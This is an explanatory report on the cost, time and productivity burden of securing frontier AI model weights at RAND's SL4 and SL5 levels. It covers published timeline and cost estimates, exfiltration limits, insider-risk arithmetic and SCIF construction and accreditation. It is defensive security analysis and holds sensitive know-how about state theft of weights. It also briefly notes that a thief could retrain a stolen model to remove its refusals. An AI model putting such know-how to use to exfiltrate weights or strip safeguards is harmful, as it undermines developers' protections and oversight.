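# The cost, time and productivity burden of protecting AI model weights at the highest security levels

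## Security levels for model weights and the kinds of cost they impose

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and anyone who copies them onto suitable computers can run the model. Some companies publish their weights. Most frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use those models only through the company's own servers. Careful corporate security can keep out casual criminals, but keeping out the intelligence services of a major state requires special buildings, vetted staff and hardware, some of which does not exist yet. This level of protection takes money and years of work, and it slows research. The few public estimates of these burdens rest mostly on expert judgement.

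### Why a thief needs little besides the weights

Training turns computing power, data and engineers' know-how into a set of files called weights. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model, at a price RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, which an engineer may be able to infer from the weights. Newer models have since overtaken these two, but weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it.

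That RAND study's first author, Sella Nevo, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that theft also removes the developer's safeguards. The thief can run the model on private machines, where the company can't monitor it, and train it further to remove its refusals. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation arrives. Nevo answered that it loses some of its value to a state in economic competition, though the theft might still be worth years of progress. He said the model remains just as useful to someone who wants to do harm with a dangerous capability, even if a better model exists elsewhere.

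Model weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and copying them out of a data centre unnoticed is hard, as *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out. The ideas behind a model are much harder to protect, and a developer could lose them even if its weights were perfectly secure. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, these ideas are spread over source code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and a brief conversation can be enough to convey some of them.

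According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

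### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from password theft to armed break-in, and estimates which attackers could carry out each. It uses these estimates to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system can probably stop. SL3, for example, corresponds to the third class.

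| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | What stands behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and company insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but start with access |
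| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | About 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4. The dollar figures still understate a state's resources, because a state can reuse much of the equipment and many of the break-in methods it has already paid for. RAND also worded SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely" stop its attackers, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop its own.

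The leading states can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones. This frequency also matters because repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. For example, if each operation had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be nearly 10 per cent.

The meaning of "SL5" has since broadened. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, published a first draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same top attacker as RAND, but RAND considered only theft or copying of the weights. The draft also protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the model's inputs and outputs, and the integrity and availability of all of these.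 Two budgets for "SL5" may therefore cover different things.

### What changes from SL3 to SL5

For each level RAND drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that its authors thought would reach the goal. The lists are cumulative, so an SL5 system also carries everything from SL1 to SL4. These are the entries that do most to drive cost:

| Measure | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the place where the weights sit | Software that makes copying hard, with output limits on some types of access | Hardware limits on all network connections, for example 5 per cent of the weights' size per year in total | At most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, by any route |
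| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Isolation | A few central stores on dedicated machines | A physically separate set-up with a few managed connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
| Suppliers | Reputable vendors that pass a security review | Source-code audits of hardware; a strict list of permitted software | In-house production or exceptionally reliable sources only |
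| Outside yardstick | US rules for contractors with sensitive unclassified data | US rules for the most sensitive unclassified government cloud services | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |
| Security team | At least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of staff if that is more | About 100 or more | No separate figure |

The output limit works because the files are so large. For a two-terabyte model, for example, a limit of five per cent a year allows 100 gigabytes, or about 3 kilobytes a second for the whole site, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. A thief who captured the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy every file. But a thief may not need every file, because a compressed copy can perform well and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advised planners to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full weights,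 which cuts the 20 years to two. It also asked for more research on where to set the threshold. The cable costs next to nothing, but the limit restricts how much data customers and researchers can get out of the building.

Layers of defence are independent if each should hold even when all the others fail. Two layers that depend on the same vulnerable component would not count as two. Testers attack every layer separately, and a failure of one counts as a failure of the system. The number of layers rises because capable states hold stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. A system with eight layers needs eight sets of design and testing work.

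At SL5, training and any research that needs direct contact with the weights take place on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection to the outside world. Staff therefore have to come to the site. The air gap also conflicts with how companies earn money from models, because customers expect to reach them online at any hour. For commercial use, RAND proposed a sealed device that would run the model but never release its weights, similar to the hardware that banks and others use to guard encryption keys. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth among the things still to be developed.

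Many of these rules apply to a company's own employees, and Nevo explained why to Rodriguez and Harris with a calculation. If 50 people can read the weights and the company is 98 per cent sure that each one is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, assuming the risks are independent.

The interviewed experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones. Measures that reduce productivity caused the most dispute. RAND offered its benchmarks for calibration and explicitly not as a standard. Any cost estimate based on the SL4 and SL5 lists is therefore an estimate for a compromise among the experts' views.

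In 2024 RAND judged that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", since several of the measures still needed development and some would probably need help from the national security community. The position had barely changed a year later, when Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out an architecture for purpose-built SL5 sites, but these have yet to be built. The design covers only inference, the running of models that have already been trained, so it leaves the problem of securing training and most research unsolved.

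### Terms from the world of classified work

SL5 is modeled on how governments protect Top Secret material, so its descriptions use government terms. A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building where the US government permits work with certain highly classified material. The directive ICD 705 governs how contractors build one. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for AI, the walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, generally without windows.

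TEMPEST is a set of standards for preventing equipment from leaking information through electromagnetic or other emissions. For example, an attacker can work out an encryption key by measuring how much electricity a computer draws from moment to moment. RAND asked for protection against only the simplest attacks of this kind at SL4, and for full protection at SL5.

Accreditation is formal approval that a facility or system meets its security requirements and may go into use. For classified work, the government gives this approval. RAND did not require government accreditation for SL5, and the draft standard lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager give the approval. A developer could therefore, in principle, build to the government's specification without waiting for government approval.

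Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated from the host machine during processing. Ordinary encryption protects a file only in storage and in transit, because a normal processor has to decrypt the file to compute with it. A white paper by Anthropic describes how an inference service could use confidential computing to protect customers' data, the model, or both. RAND included it at SL4 on two main conditions: the hardware must resist physical attack, and it must run only audited code that cannot output the weights or their key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was valuable, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In 2026 it still ranked fourth among the priorities that Gekker and colleagues collected. According to Thiergart and colleagues, makers of commercial AI chips still do not design against physical attacks.

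### Six kinds of cost

Capital cost is one-off spending on buildings, shielding, chips and rewritten software. Running cost is yearly spending on guards, device inspections and the hundred-strong security team. Calendar time is the wait between the decision to protect a model and the day the protection works. Slower research is the output a company loses when its scientists must travel to a secure room, work without familiar tools or, under the SL4 benchmark, wait at least 24 hours for approval to change code that accesses the weights. Lost staff are the people who leave or never join because they will not accept vetting, monitoring or a ban on phones. Lost revenue is the income a developer gives up because an isolated model can serve only some of its customers, or none.

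These burdens are hard to add up in dollars, partly because some would be counted twice. Slower research delays the next model, and that delay appears again as lost revenue. The burdens are also measured in different units. To convert a six-month delay into dollars, a company must estimate what a six-month lead over its competitors is worth, and that estimate can easily exceed every other figure in the total.

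A laboratory with the whole budget in hand can still be unprotected when it needs protection, because some security measures have long lead times (the time between deciding to obtain something and being able to use it). Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to such measures because they "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". Chip makers, for example, need years to add security features, and a customer who arrives after the design phase has no influence over those features.

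When tasks run in parallel, the company pays for all of them, but the total time depends only on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks. Suppose a secure building takes 24 months, suitable chips take 36 and staff vetting takes 12, and all three start together. The site opens after 36 months because the chips are on the critical path. Paying double to finish the building in a year would not open the site any sooner.

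## Published estimates of the years and money needed for SL4 and SL5

Public estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from about one year to about five. Cost estimates are rarer. One security specialist has guessed the cost as a share of an AI company's budget, another has estimated that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and hardly anyone has published a total for SL4. Nobody has yet built an SL5 system for frontier AI, so none of these estimates is based on experience.

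### Timings, from five years to one

In the summary of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND wrote that developing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND did not explain in the summary how it reached this figure or break it down by security level. The estimate includes development time because some of the measures did not yet exist, such as a sealed device for running models. RAND also listed eight urgent first steps, including gathering all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access the weights. It thought companies could finish most of these steps "within about a year" if they made them a priority, but a company that did so would still be far from SL5.

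The five-year figure was already circulating before that study appeared. Jeffrey Ladish repeated it in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, when only RAND's ten-page interim report from 2023 was public. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI, and used to work on security at Anthropic. His talk is not an independent estimate, because he told his audience that he did not know enough to judge whether five years was right and would love to see someone prove it wrong.

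In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said the group's mission was to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She also said that the work "needs to happen in one to two years". That was a deadline based on her view that human-level AI might be less than two years away, not an estimate of how long the engineering would take. She added that the effort was probably about three years late.

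By March 2026, the Task Force was aiming for SL5 optionality by 2028/2029, according to the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. This means that the slow preparations would be complete and a company could switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that houses the Task Force, estimates in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that this last step would take three to six months. It also thinks that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have begun to automate AI research.

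In 2025, Nevo proposed that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year national programme to get agencies and companies working together on the missing tools. That period does not include completing a full-scale facility, because Nevo wanted the government to build and test small prototypes first.

*Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), written in a personal capacity by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is less hopeful. It estimates that companies are "at least several years away" from even a minimal version of SL5, and gives no upper limit. One reason is that researchers rely on a great deal of software from small outside developers. The other is that staff at AI companies gossip about confidential work, a habit that a security team cannot change by publishing new instructions.

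The shortest estimate comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the security supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Dean expected a top-priority government effort to move a leading AI project from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months.

### Guesses about money

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company, or of the AI division of a larger one. He warned that the estimate was not well calibrated, and he did not say whether he meant a third every year or only while the company builds up its defences. A company with a budget of $9 billion, for example, would spend $3 billion on security and $6 billion on everything else, so security would add 50 per cent to its other costs.

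A fixed share of a developer's budget is an awkward way to express costs that don't grow in proportion to that budget. At one third, a developer with a $3 billion budget would pay $1 billion and one with a $30 billion budget would pay $10 billion. The cost of shielded computer racks may well grow that way, but the security team of about 100 people in RAND's SL4 benchmark would be about the same size at both developers.

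For a very small developer the share could be far higher. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) reports a concern from someone at a company of about 30 people that meeting advanced security requirements might force it to stop all other work and put the whole team on security. Painter, policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did not tie the remark to a particular security level, but the security team RAND estimates for SL4 would be more than three times as large as that company's staff.

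Nevo gave the other overall figure, tens of billions of dollars for full-scale, government-owned SL5 facilities. The essay does not say how many facilities this would buy, or separate the cost of security from that of the chips, power supply and cooling that any large AI data centre needs. Security could therefore account for all of the figure or only a modest part of it.

One of the polls behind Dean's forecast includes a still larger sum, more than $100 billion. The organisers put it in a question as an assumed government budget, and it is not anyone's estimate of what SL5 costs.

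Spending also does not guarantee protection. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, but China obtained many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and working inwards.

### The estimates side by side

| Source and date | Starting level and target | Time | Money | Government help | Basis |
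|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | No starting level; measures against the most capable attackers | Five years, given as an example | No total | Probably needed for SL5 | Authors' judgement in a study with 32 interviews |
| Ladish, February 2024 | Between SL2 and SL3, to SL5 | Up to five years, repeated from RAND | About a third of the budget of an AI company or division | Heavy involvement | Personal guess |
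| Dean, April 2025 | SL3 to SL5, weights only | About 12 months | No estimate | Top national priority | Scenario, informed by two small polls |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Roughly SL2 to SL3, to the option of SL5 | Goal of three years; deadline of one to two | No estimate | Coordination with industry | Group's goal and personal judgement |
| Nevo, 2025 | No starting level; option of SL5, then full-scale facilities | Two to three years of coordinated preparation | Tens of billions of dollars for the facilities | Government leads and owns | Personal judgement |
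| *Implications of the AI security gap*, 2025 | Companies as they stood, to a minimal SL5 | At least several years | No estimate | Not specified | Personal judgement |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | No starting level; option of SL5 | Ready by 2028/2029, then up to six months to activate | No total | Possibly needed, for example to vet staff | Target set after workshops with industry and government specialists |

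Several of these estimates are linked. Nevo was first author of the RAND study, Ladish had discussed the work with its authors, and both Dean and the Task Force took their levels from it. The Task Force's target is also the later version of the goal Thiergart announced. The seven rows therefore represent roughly three or four separate judgements, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

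### The AI 2027 forecast and its polls

Dean's forecast is the most detailed of these estimates. It gives security levels for six dates between December 2024 and December 2027 and defines success numerically. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company representing the leading US developer. OpenBrain has reached SL3 by December 2026. China steals its best model in early 2027, and the US government learns of the theft within a month and intervenes. By December 2027 OpenBrain is at SL5. The government is therefore involved for somewhat less than the 12 months between December 2026 and December 2027.

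Dean replaced RAND's "plausibly" with a number, counting a project as SL5 if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating a top-class attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. The time limit determines how fast the thief must copy them. Dean expected the leading model to take up 10 terabytes in April 2027 and 5 terabytes by December, so a thief would need to copy 5 terabytes a month in April and 2.5 terabytes a month by December.

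Dean's standard is easier to meet than RAND's SL5 benchmark in one respect. If a site held a 5-terabyte model and could not stop a thief from copying 1 terabyte a month, the theft would take five months and so would not count as a failure under Dean's definition. RAND's benchmark allows only 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, a twentieth of that rate.

A defender with a 95 per cent chance of defeating each attempt is also less likely to keep the weights if the attacker keeps trying. For example, if an attacker made six independent two-month attempts a year, the defender would have a 74 per cent (0.95^6) chance of keeping the weights for one year and a 54 per cent chance of keeping them for two. A company that wanted a 90 per cent chance of keeping them for two years would need about a 99.1 per cent chance of defeating each attempt.

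The 12 months apply only to weights. Dean rated algorithmic secrets, the research ideas behind the models, on a separate scale. The text of the forecast puts top-level protection for secrets in 2028, after another three to six months of effort, but its appendix shows that level in December 2027. RAND has since drawn up a separate set of levels for these secrets and listed 44 ways of stealing them.

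Dean took some of the inputs from two polls of participants in AI security workshops run by FAR.Labs, a research workspace in Berkeley. At the first, on 16 November 2024, 27 of 30 participants responded to these statements:

| Statement, slightly shortened | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
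| No AI company will "voluntarily and successfully" implement SL5 for its weights without legal pressure or strong incentives, and help from the US government | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If the government made AI security its "number one defense priority" within the next six years, with a dedicated budget above $100 billion, SL5 for an entire frontier development effort would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

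The third result is the one about time, and it supports Dean's estimate only loosely. Fifteen people doubted that six months would be enough, but they did not say how long would be. A participant who expected seven months would have given the same answer as one who expected ten years.

The second poll, held over Zoom on 23 January 2025, asked ten people for probabilities. They gave a 32.8 per cent chance that the government would "intervene urgently to bolster security to SL5 within 6 months" if it found out that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on a hacking test called Cybench. Dean wrote that this answer led to the 12-month estimate, but did not show how.

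A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the project had the same chance of finishing in each month it was still under way, and a 32.8 per cent chance of finishing within six months, its chance of being finished would pass 50 per cent after about ten and a half months. But large projects don't have a constant monthly chance of finishing, since a new building, for example, can't open in its first month. The poll question also combines two uncertainties, whether the government would act and whether six months would be enough. The poll doesn't show whether participants thought intervention was 50 per cent likely, which would imply about a 66 per cent chance of the project succeeding in six months, or 90 per cent likely, which would imply only 36 per cent.

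The same group thought that Stargate, a very large American AI computing project, or a cluster of similar size would probably not meet SL5 before 2028, and put the chance at 41.5 per cent. Dean raised this figure to account for the scenario's faster AI progress and greater government involvement, and so estimated that SL5 would be reached by the end of 2027.

### Why the numbers differ

The estimates differ most in whether they cover having the option of SL5 or operating at SL5. Nevo and the Task Force both want a company to finish the slow work in advance, so that it could move quickly if a dangerous or strategically important model appeared. Dean's 12 months include putting the protection into force. A developer that met the Task Force's target at the end of 2028 and then needed the full six months would be operating at SL5 in mid-2029.

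Some of the figures leave out whole parts of an AI company's work. The prototypes in Nevo's plan would run finished models but not support pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, and RAND's 2026 data-centre design has the same limit. The Task Force's draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be valuable for their use inside the company. It covers training, fine-tuning and experiments. In 2025 Thiergart had said it was still an open question whether a company could serve a model at all under SL5. Estimates for a site that answers customers' requests and for one that trains new models therefore have little in common, even if both are labelled SL5.

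The published figures also exclude the possible cost of changing how a company trains its models. Under the draft, each group of machines with direct access to the weights must be in a single facility, and any large transfer between facilities must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. A company that trains this way would then have to gather its computers in one place or find another method.

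The estimates also make different assumptions about buildings and chips. Nevo expects new construction, though the plan begins with a study of whether existing government and commercial sites could be retrofitted. Dean assumes that American data centres start out scattered and counts this as a handicap. In Dean's scenario, China reaches SL5 a few months before the United States, partly because it has already moved its researchers to one development zone. The scenario gives no construction schedule for the American effort's buildings or hardware.

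Lead times are the weakest point of the 12-month forecast. If the Task Force is right about how long facilities and secure hardware take, a developer can go from SL3 to SL5 in a year only if someone ordered suitable chips and prepared suitable sites long before, or if other defences can make up for the missing parts. In Dean's scenario, AI systems become better than people at cybersecurity during 2027. They could help defenders find software flaws and rewrite code very quickly, but they would do less to speed up construction.

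Everyone who discusses government help expects SL5 to need some, but they differ on how much. Thiergart and colleagues say it might be necessary where private methods fall short, especially in vetting staff. Ladish also wanted the state to test the defences, arguing that state hackers are much better than the best hired testers and use illegal methods that those testers cannot, such as placing spies inside a company. In Dean's forecast, the government treats the work as a top priority, so a company that planned to pay for SL5 alone could not rely on the forecast's timetable.

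Finally, published assessments of developers' starting level have risen. Ladish in early 2024 and Thiergart in May 2025 both put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) places them broadly at SL3 and notes that Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure, a rule that machines may run only approved programs. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its systems, but SL4 requires that limit to be enforced in hardware, and Anthropic had so far enforced it only in the network. The essay also gives reasons to doubt even the SL3 rating, including an incident in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. A plan that assumes a company starts at SL3 should therefore first check that the company meets that level.

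### What exists for SL4

No published source gives a total cost for SL4, and only one implies a time. Dean's appendix scores OpenBrain's weight security on a continuous scale, with 3.3 in December 2026, 3.8 in April 2027, 4.3 in August and 5 in December. A straight line between the April and August scores reaches 4 around June, roughly halfway through the 12 months. This estimate comes from the SL5 forecast, so it assumes the same stolen model and government rescue. It also starts from a score of 3.3, which means the company has already done part of the work.

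The remaining evidence is about difficulty. RAND observed that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one level to the next, but did not quantify the increase. Thiergart thought that companies could reach SL4 without the industry-wide and government coordination that SL5 requires. Ladish suspected that ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to get some companies to SL4, but not to SL5. If they are right, a developer could start an SL4 programme on its own, which would remove one large source of delay.

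The cost of SL4 also depends on how many models a company protects at that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for starting with internal models that are riskier than anything the company has released, such as versions without safety training, and protecting them against at least the attackers that define SL4. A developer could try the stricter rules on this smaller set before extending them company-wide. The essay does not estimate how much this would save, and without such an estimate a company can budget for SL4 only by pricing each part separately.

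### Which estimates can be compared

RAND's five-year figure and the Task Force's target are the closest match. Both allow time to develop missing technology, and five years from RAND's publication in mid-2024 is mid-2029, inside or just after the Task Force's window. However, RAND's figure runs until the measures are in use, while the Task Force's target only requires them to be ready for use.

The Task Force's two dates can also be compared, since they describe the same goal. The first, three years from May 2025, was May 2028. The later target is 2028/2029, so the date has either held or slipped by as much as a year and a half. A slip would not be surprising, but two statements from one organisation are too few to show a trend.

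The two cost estimates can't be compared without further assumptions. A third of a company's budget would equal $20 billion, the low end of "tens of billions", only if that budget were $60 billion. The first estimate also covers one developer's spending on security, while the second covers national facilities that several developers might share.

The most useful comparison for a planner is between the Task Force's estimate of six months and Dean's of 12, because both cover the time from an urgent decision to working protection. Participants in the 2024 workshop mostly doubted that anyone could do this in six months, even with more than $100 billion. The Task Force's estimate is consistent with their view because its six months start only after years of ordering hardware and preparing buildings. A developer that skips this preparation should not expect to finish in six months and has little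 reason to count on finishing in 12.

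## Building and accrediting secure facilities

Constructing a secure building is one of the slow preparations a developer must finish before it can switch SL5 on quickly. The US government has built sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) for decades, so planners can learn from its rules, prices and delays. But those facilities are rooms and office buildings, and none of the prices below comes from an AI data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts.

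### The steps from site to approval

The US Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) sets out the order of work for military SCIFs. Private developers do not have to follow it, but it applies ICD 705, the directive on which Thiergart and colleagues base the physical rules of the draft SL5 standard.

The choice of site comes first because the surroundings affect how much protection the walls need. A SCIF on a military base in the United States normally needs no special shielding against emissions, but one that is off a base, or shares a wall, floor or ceiling with a non-government tenant, may need it. Guards also have to be close, because the draft standard requires them to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material stays out in the open, or within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers whenever the room is empty. Staff can't lock a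 running cluster in a container, so a data hall would presumably fall under the 5-minute rule.

Next the developer decides which rooms need SCIF-type construction. Thiergart and colleagues call these areas Red Zones, and every system with network access to the protected information must be inside one. This includes office terminals as well as servers, so the floor area depends largely on how many people have terminals. The Department of Defense advises merging scattered secure rooms into one with compartments inside, which saves on alarms, accreditation work and upkeep.

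The developer must also decide how much of ICD 705 to apply. Under the draft, this depends on whether the developer is guarding only against theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage and theft of research ideas. The draft doesn't list what a weights-only project could leave out, but sound insulation is an obvious candidate because terabytes of weights are too large to convey in conversation.

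During design, a site security manager writes a construction security plan. For a government SCIF, an accrediting official must approve this plan before the construction contract is awarded. US companies must do the design and general construction, using US citizens or other "US persons", such as permanent residents, unless the official accepts other safeguards. A government specialist reviews the likely emissions and picks the most cost-effective countermeasures. Expensive ones, such as shielded enclosures, need the accrediting official's approval.

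The builders then enclose the secure area completely, running its walls from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, past any ceiling tiles, and sealing the openings for pipes, ducts and cables. The draft specifies Sound Group 3 or 4, two ratings for how well the walls block speech. At Group 3, a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it.

Builders install radio shielding before they close up the walls. Where a military project needs it, they put metal foil between two layers of plasterboard, cover the floor and ceiling, and connect all the pieces electrically without gaps. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding for Red Zones in general, so their draft is stricter than the military's usual practice on a US base. They also ban wireless devices and require special power equipment to prevent eavesdropping through the power lines. Every entrance has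 a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorised person inside. Alarm sensors cover the entrances and detect movement in the rooms.

The site security manager inspects the work during construction, because the seals and foil inside the walls can't be seen once the walls are finished. When construction ends, the manager sends the security plan, checklists and emissions paperwork to the accrediting official, who decides whether the facility may operate. The US Navy's construction command, NAVFAC (2022), tells its staff that accreditation starts in the planning phase and must be complete by handover, since the building can't be used without it.

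### Who approves a building with nothing classified in it

A company that holds no classified material cannot normally get this approval from the government. Adamo Security, a SCIF builder, tells clients they need a sponsor, which is the government agency that has given them a classified contract or plans to. According to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), this means a company needs a SCIF to win classified work but can't justify having one without that work.

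The draft SL5 standard lets a company approve its own building. This probably saves time, since coordinating with outside government representatives is the main hurdle in accreditation, according to Adamo Security.

The draft's process also weakens the check, because the site security manager could both assemble the evidence and judge it, whereas in the military process a separate official judges it. A company could reserve the decision for its chief security officer, but that officer would still work for a business that loses money every month the building stands empty. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification.

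A company working alone also has to guess how much shielding is enough, because it lacks access to the relevant government information. The government classifies the emissions weaknesses of a particular site and the recommended countermeasures as at least Confidential, and its list of threats by country as Secret.

Outside inspection would help, but inspectors would need a standard to inspect against, and IAPS found in 2025 that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It wanted NIST, the US standards agency, to write one in phases, starting with current best practice and ending with protection against state attackers. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* was still calling for a federal baseline for the physical security of data centres. For now, a developer that wants government approval needs either classified work and a sponsor, or space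 in a cloud region that the government has already accredited.

### Published prices and delays

The most detailed official price model for secure facilities is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014. It starts from the price of an ordinary administrative building and adds percentages for the SCIF's size, the threat, radio shielding and location. In one worked example, for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States without shielding, the ordinary building costs $252 a square foot. SCIF construction adds $202 a square foot, and security labour, which includes the people who watch the builders, adds $227, for a total addition of about $3.2 million. Radio shielding would have raised the construction addition from 80 to 150 per cent of the ordinary price.

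Trade sources give wide ranges for the cost of building a SCIF. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, from early 2025, puts the average at $350 to $1,000 a square foot, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* says construction often costs more than $500 a square foot. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, estimates only what security adds to normal building costs, which is at least $50 a square foot for basic security and $1,000 or more for high-end facilities. Its figures can't be averaged with the other two sources' figures, which are full prices.

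Older prices may also be too low for new projects. According to Area Development, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was updating ICD 705 in 2025 for the first time since 2010, with more protection against emissions and radio signals. Contractors would generally have four to five years to comply.

Adamo Security has very rarely seen even the smallest project go from bidding to move-in within six months. Plante Moran says the whole process, from construction to accreditation, can take up to several years. Bryan Construction warns in *Secure Facilities and SCIFs* that a delay in critical materials can set a project back by 20 to 30 weeks. All three companies are speaking from experience and give no data on individual projects.

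A secure facility can stay close to its budget and still be years late. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that by February 2018 the new headquarters of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, was 29 months behind schedule, while its cost had risen by only 9.4 per cent, from $564 million to $617.1 million. The causes included design deficiencies, inaccurate cost estimates, fire, floods and mould. The planners had also not involved enough experts when they set the requirements. Most of these problems could affect any large building, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of SCIF rules in particular.

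### A secure office for 200 researchers

The Army's price model can give a rough cost for a research office. This illustrative example assumes 200 people with 200 square feet each, or 40,000 square feet in total, all inside a Red Zone. The ordinary building costs $487 a square foot, the figure for a large military headquarters at 2021 prices in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *SAS Standard Design Program Areas*. The percentages come from the 2012 model and are for a SCIF of this size in the United States, in the model's lowest threat category.

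| | Without radio shielding | With radio shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building | $19.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Extra construction | $15.6 million (80%) | $29.2 million (150%) |
| Security labour during the project | $17.5 million (90%) | $19.5 million (100%) |
| Total | $52.6 million | $68.2 million |
| Security cost per researcher | $166,000 | $244,000 |

The right-hand column is the closer match for SL5, since the draft standard requires shielding. RAND's SL4 list covers only the simplest emissions attacks, so the left-hand column might be enough for a developer aiming for SL4, if it built to SCIF standards at all. In the model's highest threat category, security labour would cost a further $7.8 million.

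Area Development's range would give a much lower total of $14 million to $40 million. The example may overstate the cost because it starts from the price of a military headquarters, or understate it because it uses 2021 prices. It may also omit some items. The Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) excludes alarm installation, electronic security systems, cybersecurity and design from its ordinary building prices, so an estimate based on the guide's newer prices would need to add them.

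Floor area is the easiest thing to cut. If 50 researchers at a time used a shared 10,000-square-foot Red Zone and did their other work elsewhere, the security cost with shielding would fall from $48.7 million to about $12 million. The researchers would lose time waiting and walking between rooms.

### A secured data hall

Few people work in a data hall, so there is less conversation to protect and less traffic through the mantraps. The machines, and the power and cooling they need, cause most of the difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues ask for shielded racks in weight enclaves, the most isolated zones, where systems can access the weights directly. They have not settled how strong the rack shielding must be, or whether to isolate each enclave by rack, room or building.

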